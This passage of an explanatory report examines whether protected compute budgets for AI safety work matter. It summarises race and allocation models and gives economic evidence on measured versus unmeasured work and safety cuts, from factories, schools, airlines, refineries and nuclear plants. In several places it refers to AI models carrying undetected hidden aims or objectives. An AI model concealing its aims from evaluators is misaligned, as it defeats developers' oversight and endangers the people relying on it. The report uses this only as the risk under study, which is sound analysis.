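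Taking compute from capability work for safety also reduces the service customers receive, because better models reach them later. The size of the loss depends on whether customers can use the research chips that capability work no longer needs after the takeoff period. If they can use all of them immediately, any delay also postpones a large increase in service, and the loss is 10.8 percent. If the chips don't suit customers' needs, the loss is 5.8 percent. Per unit of lost service, it is better to take safety compute from customers in the first case and from capability work in the second.

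Gan gives a threshold for deciding where the next unit of safety compute should come from. He starts from a split of 50 percent of compute for capability work, 14.8 percent for safety and 35.2 percent for customers, who have already given up as much as the 11.5 percent limit allows. The next unit should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period, and from capability work if they could use less.

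Whether safety compute should come from capability work or from customers depends on the share of compute that capability work starts with. If that share is more than 64 percent, capability work should supply the safety compute regardless of what customers could use later, because each percentage point it gives up causes so little delay. If the share is less than 42 percent, the safety compute should come from customers, even if they could use none of the freed chips.

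Gan places Anthropic above the upper line based on the 73 percent minimum from its accounts, though he acknowledges that capability work's true share could be below the line. Excluding free users, and then about 6 percent of the remainder for safety work, lowers the minimum to roughly 62 percent, so the accounts don't show which side of the line Anthropic is on.

If extra compute loses its value to customers faster than Gan assumes, taking compute from them does more harm, and the case for taking it from capability work is stronger. He cites short-run estimates of demand for language models that suggest it does lose value faster. The case is also stronger if the regulator is willing to sacrifice more service. Beyond about 30 percent of takeoff-period services, customers have so little compute left that capability work is the better source even if they could use all the freed chips.

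Gan's comparison includes only the services customers lose and the danger the regulator avoids. A company's managers would also consider lost revenue and a smaller lead over rivals, so they could reach a different conclusion from the same information.

### Why safety spending should come early

If safety's share of compute stays constant, the 11.5 percent limit on lost services allows a share of 14.8 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early, with the same total loss of services, lowers it to 51 percent. In this plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps until it returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale, around month 15. All the extra safety compute comes from customers' share. Letting the regulator slow capability work as well lowers the probability by less than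 one additional percentage point.

Early safety work does more good because knowledge gained in month 2 reduces the danger for the next 16 months, while knowledge gained in month 17 reduces it for only one. Giving safety a given share of compute also takes less service away from customers early on, because the developer starts with about an eighth of the compute it has in month 18 and its models are weaker.

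One objection is that researchers may learn little about dangerous models before those models exist. Gan tests this by letting safety work become three times as productive over the takeoff period, and finds that safety's share should still fall relative to customers' share. That result could reverse only if productivity rose by a factor of more than about 3.2. Real safety work could easily improve by that much if, for example, the hidden aims that matter appear only in the strongest models.

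The case for early spending also depends on whether researchers learn according to the share of compute they receive or the amount. In the baseline, they learn as much in a month from 5 percent of a small total as from 5 percent of a large one. If learning depended on the amount instead, later safety work would benefit from the developer's growth, which would weaken the case for spending early.

### A scenario, not an estimate

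The fall from 75 to 51 percent is a scenario result, not an estimate of real danger. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI. In the same example, strict regulation cuts the probability to about 40 percent. Gan assumes a 12-month pause at the start would have this effect and sets the productivity of safety work to match. If the pause cut the probability to 30 or 50 percent instead, his best customer-funded plan would leave it at 43 or 58 percent, respectively.

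Gan also runs the model with a starting probability of 25 percent, which the early-spending plan lowers to 14 percent. He scales the danger down without changing how well safety work reduces it, so the plan removes almost half of the total hazard in both cases. The second result is therefore not independent support for the first.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger instead continued at full strength and declined only as safety knowledge grew, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would leave the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

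Gan's model represents the whole race with one regulated developer. The 12-month limit on delay represents a rival that might overtake it, but the rival never reacts, and the developer has no aims of its own. Gan also keeps safety's share of compute at 5 percent or more. The model therefore can't show whether a developer free to choose its own split would let capability work crowd out safety.

### What competition adds

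*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that pursue their own interests. Each developer buys compute at a market price and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its performance divided by the combined performance of all developers. If one of two equal rivals doubles its performance, its chance rises from one half to two thirds.

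The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and every developer suffers a loss. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster. A developer that moves compute from safety to performance therefore improves its own chance of winning, while its rivals share the added risk of disaster.

The model measures a developer's safety as the odds that it does not cause a disaster:

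safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

A is the productivity of safety work, and α is how strongly safety responds to compute. θ is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. Performance grows with the compute spent on it raised to the power β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The developer then doubles its compute for both safety and capability. If θ is 2, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, or 74 percent. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 4.8 to 1, or 83 percent. A developer can therefore become less likely to avoid disaster even if its safety team keeps its share of a growing budget and doubles its compute.

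For the same reason, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. When it is, a higher price reduces performance enough to outweigh the loss of safety compute. They tested this and their other findings numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

The model puts a price on compute but no ceiling on how much a developer can buy, so a developer can buy more for safety without taking any from performance. Competition still affects what it buys. If one developer gets compute so cheaply that its rivals can hardly compete, it can shift its focus from performance to safety, and the probability of disaster falls towards zero. This result depends on the prize being fixed in size. A developer that also valued better performance for its own sake, or wanted advanced AI sooner, would have a reason to keep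 improving performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models something closer to a budget ceiling. Firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When a fixed pool of industry resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

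In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on which side of the same critical size the market is on. Raising a developer's budget ceiling therefore doesn't reliably make its AI systems safer.

A race can also make a protected share of compute for safety less effective. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models three developers that each choose how much compute to put into capability work. Gan sets their eagerness to win so that racing takes them through the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, without slowing the race, would lower the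 probability only to about 54 percent.

Those figures depend on the same assumptions about danger and diminishing returns to safety compute as Gan's model of one developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two competing profit-maximising firms with equal capabilities both pause if they are not too far above a safety threshold, and race only if they are further above it.

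### The productivity of safety work

In the models by Gan and by Jensen and colleagues, the productivity of safety work is a known number. Managers at a real developer have to estimate it, often from results that are hard to interpret, and neither model includes the reasons their estimates might be wrong.

Gan considers a regulator who must fix the shares of compute before knowing how well safety work performs. He tries 13 versions of the technology, including some in which safety work is only a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also speed up capability progress, not knowing which version is true raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points.

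Despite this result, a manager's misjudgement could still do harm. Gan's regulator decides in advance how much service customers may lose and uses that allowance to reduce danger, however productive safety work turns out to be. But a manager must first decide how much to give up for safety. In the earlier example of a developer with 100 units of compute, discounting unproven claims cut safety's allocation from 25 units to 10.

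Jensen and colleagues allow developers to be mistaken about A. A developer that overestimates A thinks safety is easy to achieve and sees less need to invest in it. The managers in the 100-unit example underspend for the opposite reason, because they doubt that safety work achieves much. In Jensen and colleagues' model, test results and accidents never change a developer's mistaken belief.

Both models also treat safety work as a single activity, so they can't test the claim that a shared ceiling shifts it towards what is easy to measure.

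## Experiments on what people neglect when only part of their work is measured

Economists have tested in factories, schools, clinics and nursing homes whether people shift effort towards work that is measured. These tests are hard to run. Researchers have to observe a task that the employer can't see, and do so without the workers noticing, because people who expect a check may behave differently.

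### Factory work that nobody checked

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China, who did simple jobs such as packing alarms and fitting parts into clocks. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and kept no record of who had made which item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded who had made it.

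Each session took about three days. After a normal first day, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped conditions. The target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised output by 16 percent and defects by 72 percent. The increase in defects was small in absolute terms because defects were rare to begin with. Out of every 1,000 mistakes that workers could have made, they made about 9 before the experiment, 12 with the encouraging letter and 16 with the bonus. Output still rose after subtracting defects. A factory that loses little from a faulty clock might well accept that trade, but an AI developer that overlooks one hidden aim in a model might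 lose far more than it gained from faster work.

The encouraging letter raised output by 9 percent, and when Hong and colleagues compared each worker with their own earlier record, they found no significant rise in defects. These workers could evidently speed up somewhat without becoming careless, so the extra defects under the bonus probably came from workers shifting effort away from quality.

Nearly all of the effect came from factories that normally paid by the hour, where the bonus raised output by 29 percent and defects by 97 percent. In factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by about 4 percent and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues reported the same difference when they published the study in 2018. They suspect that workers on piece rates were already close to their top speed. But the factories had chosen their own pay systems and their workers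 did different jobs, so something else about the factories could explain the difference.

If the suspicion is right, rewarding measured work does the most damage when staff have not been rewarded for it before. Researchers on fixed salaries are in that position when a developer first ties their career prospects to benchmark scores.

### Published and unpublished quality in nursing homes

In 2002 the American agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began publishing some of the quality measures its inspectors collected on nursing homes. *Multitasking at work*, a review by the economist Ann Bartel for IZA World of Labor, describes Lu's 2012 study of the change, which found that the homes improved on the published measures but became significantly worse on the unpublished ones. Lu had too little data to tell whether residents were worse off overall.

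This natural experiment (a change that researchers study but did not arrange) is unusually relevant to AI developers because the agency changed what the public could see rather than anyone's pay, and whole organisations responded by moving resources between kinds of care. Inspectors also kept recording the unpublished measures, so checks with unpublished results may give weak protection when customers can compare organisations on other results.

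### When workers expect a check

In many other studies, rewards for quantity did little or no damage to quality. Hong and colleagues argue that this is often because the employer could see the quality, even though it didn't pay for it. Their best comparison is an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality. A bonus for quantity raised output, and Hossain and List found no sign that workers sacrificed quality to earn it.

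A study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor, which Hong and colleagues summarise, is closer to research work. The *Journal of Public Economics* paid some of its referees, the scholars who assess submitted papers, for sending in their reports on time, and those reports arrived much faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. A shorter report can be just as useful, so this is at most mild evidence of neglect. The study suggests that experts who care about their reputation with one reader will protect the work that reader sees.

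An employer can also penalize poor work after it is discovered. When the Safelite Auto Glass Company began paying its fitters for each windscreen they installed, productivity rose by over 40 percent within a year but installation quality fell, according to IZA World of Labor. Safelite then required fitters to repair their faulty installations before taking new jobs. This remedy works only if faults appear soon and the firm knows who caused them. If a safety team missed a hidden objective in a model, it might not be discovered for years, if ever, and by then many people would have worked on the model.

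Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, set out to explain why the evidence on neglect is so mixed. Hong and colleagues report that people on a piece rate in these experiments produced better work than people on a flat wage, contrary to the simple prediction that paying for quantity lowers quality. The title suggests that workers may take a reward for quantity as a sign that the employer watches closely, and so take more care over everything.

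If that is the reason, the protection depends on workers being unsure what their employer can see. It could disappear once they learn that nobody inspects the unrewarded part. AI researchers often know better than their managers which properties of a model nobody can test, so they are less likely to believe wrongly that someone is inspecting their unrewarded work.

### Tasks that compete and tasks that help each other

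Two large experiments with teachers had different results for unrewarded work. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A charity chose 50 of them at random and offered their teachers prizes for high or improved average scores on the district's exams. The prizes were goods such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away from the exams, the charity gave a very low score to any pupil who did not take them.

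Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on each teacher's results, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school's results, and 100 to no bonus. The bonuses averaged about 3 percent of annual salary and rewarded gains in mathematics and language. The researchers also tested pupils in science and social studies, which did not count toward the bonuses.

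The table compares pupils in schools with and without rewards after two years. Differences in scores are in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded exams | +0.14 | +0.27 in mathematics, +0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded exams | −0.02 on a separate set of exams | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |
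| Teachers' attendance | No significant change | Not the main source of the gains |

The Kenyan teachers responded to the formula quite narrowly. Schools' scores on it rose by 0.22 standard deviations in the second year, but about two thirds of the gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams. The rest came from higher marks, at least partly because pupils got better at answering multiple-choice questions. Schools held more exam preparation sessions, but teachers set no more homework and were absent as often as before, and dropout rates did not change.

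Even so, Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to the work that the prizes didn't reward. Teachers in comparable schools were absent about 20 percent of the time, so teachers in the study probably had time to add exam practice without cutting ordinary lessons. But the estimate for the unrewarded exams is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11, so it doesn't rule out moderate harm.

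The Kenyan study also suggests that people's own accounts of how an incentive affected them can be unreliable. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between schools with prizes and schools without. Most public evidence on safety work at AI developers is also self-reported.

In India, pupils improved even in the subjects that carried no bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute this to gains in language and mathematics helping pupils learn science and social studies. After accounting for those gains, they found that pupils in bonus schools did no better than others in the unrewarded subjects, and there is weak evidence that they did slightly worse in second-year science. The gains in science therefore probably came from pupils reading and calculating better, rather than from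 teachers putting more effort into science lessons.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also explain why a bonus can do good even if it distorts how teachers spend their time. The result depends on how much more teachers work and how much less useful the rewarded activity is. Suppose a teacher gives 20 hours of good lessons a week, and each hour produces one unit of learning. A bonus leads her to work 30 hours, all on exam drills. If an hour of drills produces 0.8 units, pupils learn 24 units a week instead of 20, but if it produces 0.5, they learn only 15. In this example, the bonus helps only if an hour of drills produces more than two thirds of a unit.

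India plausibly met both conditions for a good result. A national survey had found that a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half of all teachers were teaching, so teachers had a lot of unused time. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may not differ much from ordinary teaching. Neither condition seems likely to hold for an AI researcher who already works long hours and whose benchmark work teaches her little about a model's hidden aims. The Indian result is a better guide for projects that serve both safety and capability.

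Differences between the two programmes could also explain part of the contrast. In India, bonuses for individual teachers raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for bonuses shared across a school, and all the Kenyan prizes were shared. The Indian tests also included questions designed to test conceptual understanding, and pupils in bonus schools improved on these as much as on routine questions. A reward tied to a broad test is harder to earn through drills alone. In Kentucky, which took a narrower approach, scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards but by much less on another test, according to Glewwe and colleagues.

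The Indian gains persisted over a longer period. Muralidharan (2011) reports in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonuses finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.35 ahead in language. In Kenya, the effect on the scores used in the reward formula had disappeared a year after the prizes stopped.

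### How far professional motivation helps

Evidence on doctors and lawyers suggests that even people who take pride in their work respond to rewards, though it does not suggest that they abandon all their unmeasured work.

Some doctors in Quebec switched from earning a fee for each service to a mixed system that paid a fixed sum per day and only part of the fee. Dumont and co-authors studied the change, and according to a review in IZA World of Labor, the doctors provided fewer billable services but spent more time on each. The review treats this as better care, which is probably right, though a longer appointment doesn't always help the patient. If care did improve, the doctors' professional standards had not been enough to ensure that level of care when every additional service earned a full fee.

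Partners at an international law firm behaved similarly. The firm had paid them only for hours billed to clients, which gave them no reason to train junior lawyers or pass work to them. It then cut the commission on billed hours and added a bonus based partly on counts of other activities and partly on colleagues' judgement. The partners billed significantly fewer hours and spent more time on the other activities, while their teams took over billable work. Profits from the teams' work rose in the short term, but the researchers could not estimate the long-term effect.

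An AI developer could copy this by giving credit for safety work in performance reviews. The law firm had an easier problem, however, because it could at least count the hours that partners spent on training. A developer can also count the hours staff spend looking for hidden aims, but those hours are a poor measure of how good the search was. Relying on managers' judgement instead takes a lot of their time, and Bartel warns that it gives staff a reason to curry favour with whoever evaluates them.

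Goodwill towards an employer can also lead people to do unmeasured work well. In an experiment by Kim and Slonim, summarised by Hong and colleagues, workers paid a generous flat wage to enter data responded with more accurate entries but not more entries. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages and suggests that well-paid researchers without individual targets may maintain quality even when nobody measures it.

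Promotions can have the same effect as bonuses. Manufacturing workers in Australia gave their colleagues less help when promotion depended heavily on individual performance, according to IZA World of Labor. Helping a colleague does not show up in the helper's own results, and neither does reading another team's model transcripts for signs of trouble.

### From individual workers to a shared budget

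These studies are mainly relevant to how an employee divides a working week. They make it plausible that AI researchers would move some time away from unmeasured safety work if measured results decided their pay or promotion. The risk is greatest where the two kinds of work compete for the same hours and nobody whose opinion the researchers value will see the neglected part. The size of the shift is much harder to predict, because the largest effects come from simple factory tasks under a generous bonus that lasted about a day, and the effect on journal referees was small.

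Bartel expects the problem to be more common in jobs that require judgement, including those of software engineers and scientists. She says that researchers need to study such workers much more, and that firms are often reluctant to share the data. An employer that changes how it pays people may also change its training or recruitment at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused any difference.

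There is less evidence on how a head office divides a fixed sum among teams. The nursing home evidence comes closest, because each home had to divide limited staff and money among kinds of care. An AI developer that wins customers with published benchmark scores might likewise move staff away from tests whose results it does not publish. But the researchers compared measures the agency published with measures it did not, rather than comparing homes that reserved money for care outside the published measures with homes that did not.

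One division of a British distributor of heating and plumbing products stopped basing bonuses on each branch's profit and began basing them on a branch scorecard of 16 equally weighted measures, including customer and employee satisfaction. Sales and costs both rose relative to a similar division that kept the old system, but profits rose only in branches with more experienced managers. The scorecard gave managers more targets but no guidance on how to trade one off against another. Adding a safety score to a capability team's targets could leave its managers with the same difficulty.

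The Indian trial varied budgets as well as pay. Muralidharan and Sundararaman gave 100 further schools an extra teacher and another 100 a cash grant for materials. These additions improved scores less than half as much as the bonuses did, although they cost more. But both added to a school's resources, so no head teacher had to take money from one activity to pay for another.

A direct test at an AI developer would give randomly chosen safety teams their own compute for several months while the others applied to the common pool. Outside reviewers would then judge all of the teams' work, including work that produced no scores, without knowing which teams had their own compute. Even a large developer may have too few safety teams for such a test to detect a moderate effect.

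## Safety at companies short of money: accident records and investigations

No company seems to have run a trial of protected safety budgets. The closest evidence is economists' comparisons of accident records at companies that are and aren't short of money, and official investigations of disasters at organisations that had cut their spending. Nearly all of it comes from older industries such as manufacturing, aviation and oil refining, and it concerns physical harm.

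### Debt, cash and injuries at work

American employers have to log any injury that needs more than first aid, and a federal agency collects those logs from a large sample of workplaces each year. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched the logs to the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. The sample has 43,721 annual records from 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. Cohn and Wardlaw suspected that a company short of money would readily cut safety spending, because the benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell what the spending prevented.

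In workplaces that appear in the data more than once, injuries rose after the owner took on more debt. When debt rose by an amount equal to 22 percent of the company's assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate rose 5.6 percent the following year. At the sample average, that is an increase from about 4.1 to about 4.4 injuries per 100 workers a year. Injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work for at least a day rose 6.5 percent. A company's later debt was unrelated to its earlier injuries, which is some evidence that the injuries did not cause the borrowing.

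More direct measures of a shortage of money gave weaker results. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the difference disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time. They therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the companies affected by each event with similar companies that were not.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Injury rate, for a change in cash flow of one standard deviation | Main weakness |
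|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% lower with more cash | Less certain when the comparison is within industries |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those of companies with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% higher with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% lower with more cash | Only 19 companies affected |

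These percentages are for a very large change in cash flow, since one standard deviation is 14.6 percent of a company's assets. The tax holiday let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. At the companies that had such profits, they came to about 4 percent of assets, and the injury rate fell by about 2.4 percent relative to the comparison group. None of the three tests is convincing alone, but they covered almost unrelated groups of companies, so another explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all three.

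An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer violations of safety rules at companies with more debt, which seems to contradict these results, but its sample was small. Cohn and Wardlaw also suggest that companies short of money may cut spending that affects injuries without breaking any rule an inspector checks. Their inspection records would then look good while more people got hurt. This would resemble the shift towards measurable safety work that the second claim predicts, though neither study shows it directly.

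The companies may not have saved money in the long run. When a company's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its value was later 6.1 percent lower. Using many assumptions, Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury cost the company nearly $99,000. A company that needs cash this quarter may still accept that cost.

Lenders' demands can have a similar effect. Loan agreements usually contain conditions, called covenants, and breaking one gives the lender more say over how the borrower operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety gets worse for rank-and-file employees after such a breach, and attributes this to the lender's pressure to cut costs.

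Companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, according to Cohn and Wardlaw, so economists have to infer cuts from injuries. But injuries could also rise because crews work faster while the safety budget stays the same. Nobody recorded how each company set its safety budget, so economists also can't tell from the data whether a protected budget would have prevented any of the extra injuries.

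### Companies close to a target

Companies that aren't poor can also be under financial pressure. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies whose profits matched or just exceeded analysts' forecasts with companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. Companies in the first group are more likely to have adjusted their operations to reach the forecast. The data cover 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 annual workplace records, according to MetroForensics (2017).

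OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured in a year at companies that met or just beat their earnings forecast, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, a difference of roughly 12 percent. Caskey and Ozel's own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), links the difference to two changes. Among the companies that just reached their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. The spending cuts are consistent with a cut to the safety budget. The higher output means that people worked faster or longer, which a protected safety budget would not have stopped.

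The relation was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise an employer's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, managers had a more immediate reason to notice injuries. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a large customer that asks for safety evidence before renewing a contract, although that customer would still see only what somebody can measure.

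*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially those with weak internal governance, and more discussion of safety on their calls with investors. Analysts can apparently monitor companies as well as put pressure on them. These are all correlations, and a company that just reaches its forecast may differ from others in ways the data don't record.

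This evidence may fit AI developers better than studies of companies that are running out of cash. A developer that sells shares to the public will face a profit forecast every quarter, and a launch date can put staff under the same kind of pressure. In both cases, a manager is most tempted to skip work when the target is close enough to meet that way and nobody will miss the work that week.

### Airline profits and accidents

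Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She used each airline's profit from the previous year because an accident could itself lower profit in the year it happened. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, flying in Alaska and abroad, and industry-wide changes in each year.

Airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. The margin of error on that estimate just includes the possibility of no effect. When Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the effect was larger and clearer. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety.

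The effect was strongest at the smaller carriers, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. She suggests that large airlines may have better access to money, or that the federal regulator may watch them more closely and leave them less room to cut safety spending. If the regulator is the reason, outside rules can keep that spending steady when profits fall. Even the small carriers in her sample were among the country's larger airlines, so the result provides little evidence about tiny operators.

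Rose also studied incidents, dangerous events that don't end in serious damage or injury. They are far more common than accidents, which makes patterns easier to detect. Each additional percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents among the smaller carriers, while higher profits were associated with more reported incidents among the largest. But airlines have some discretion over what they report, and a careful airline may report more. Counts of safety incidents at AI developers have the same problem, because a company that looks harder will find more.

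Madsen later reached a different conclusion from Rose about airlines in serious financial trouble. He examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than their goal, according to BYU, the university that publicised his work. Each 10 percent deviation from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. His result resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding about companies close to their forecasts. It suggests that a shortage of money and pressure to reach a target are separate dangers, and that the pressure may matter more at companies that can still hope to reach the target.

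### Why profit-seeking nuclear plants stayed safe

Around 2000, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept.

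Safety did not get worse on any of her measures, and it seemed to improve. The reactors under new owners had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity. Davis and Wolfram had found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

Hausman explains this by the money owners lose when a reactor is idle. If a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and sells each one for $20 more than it costs to produce, a day's shutdown loses the owner $480,000, and a $5 million repair pays for itself if it prevents an 11-day shutdown. Under the old rules, a utility could charge customers enough to cover its costs, so it lost less when a reactor was idle. The new owners may have had more reason to maintain their plants because they cared more about profit.

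The improvement itself is in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors of method and data in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they excluded 2008 and 2009, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Hausman published a reply the same year. Most relevant here, even Lei and Tsai's figures give no clear sign that the sales made these shutdowns more common.

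Hausman's explanation depends on conditions that an AI developer may not meet. Her data cover small and medium failures, since nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown. The law limits owners' liability for a catastrophe, so they have too little incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and it might not hold for a plant whose owner already expects to shut it permanently.

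The main difference between reactors and AI models is how closely safety is tied to output. A reactor with a faulty pump stops producing, so the fault soon costs the owner money. An AI model with an undiscovered hidden aim can keep serving customers for as long as nothing goes wrong. Reliability failures, such as crashes or absurd answers, are more like the faulty pump, and a developer's commercial interest should protect work on those quite well.

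### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid and vapour escaped from a vent straight into the air. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), that cost-cutting in the 1990s by Amoco, the previous owner, and then by BP had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe.

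Soon after its merger with Amoco, BP ordered a 25 percent cut across the budget, according to CBS News. Unless someone reserves money for replacing old equipment, much of a uniform cut will probably come from that work, because a refinery can postpone it for years without losing output but can't run a shift without operators or crude oil.

BP's own audits and investigations had already identified many of the problems, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007), which covered the agency's news conference. The theories of internal budgets described earlier assume that headquarters can't verify what a division knows. Here the knowledge was in documents that headquarters could have read, and BP still didn't make the repairs. BP said it disagreed with parts of the agency's report but gave no details.

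A second investigation examined why the company had believed it was safe. At the agency's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguishes personal safety, which means preventing falls, cuts and similar injuries to workers, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials contained so that they don't burn, explode or poison people.

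BP had concentrated on personal safety and greatly improved its injury rates. Izundu reported that the panel concluded BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that process safety was acceptable too. The two kinds of safety depend on different work. Handrails and protective gloves reduce injuries but do not stop a tower from overflowing.

Injuries are much more common than major explosions, which explains much of the mistake. Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major explosion. If a new programme halves the injuries, managers will see it within a year or two. If neglect makes an explosion ten times as likely, the chance of getting through the next ten years without one falls only from 99 to 90 percent, so the explosion record will probably look the same as it would under good maintenance.

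BP's bonus plan for the refinery reinforced the error. The agency found that cost targets carried half the weight in the plan and safety a tenth, and that the only safety measure was the injury rate. That rate does not measure the risk of a major accident, so the plan was close to the arrangement that Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, also focused on injury rates, sending its inspectors mainly to sites where they were high. The Chemical Safety Board said this had reduced attention to rarer but catastrophic accidents, according to CBS News. According to *Blame Goes to Both BP, OSHA in Texas City Blast*, the board recommended that the regulator require refineries and chemical plants to assess how budget cuts, mergers and reorganisations affect safety, and that BP adopt new indicators of safety performance.

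Texas City is the clearest case in this section for the second claim. An AI developer's refusal rate resembles BP's injury rate: both measure something real, respond quickly to effort and can improve for years while a different danger grows. This is only an analogy, and no public evidence shows that managers at an AI developer have mistaken a better refusal rate for a reduction in other dangers.

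The case is weaker evidence for the first claim. The panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects. Investigations also provide much better evidence of how a cut could lead to an accident than of how often cuts do, because investigators study the refineries that explode and not the ones that made similar cuts without an accident. If seven in ten refineries cut their budgets in the 1990s, about seven in ten explosions would have followed a cut even if the cuts had been harmless.

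### Columbia and who pays the safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punctured the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. In its main report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered NASA's organisation and culture as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

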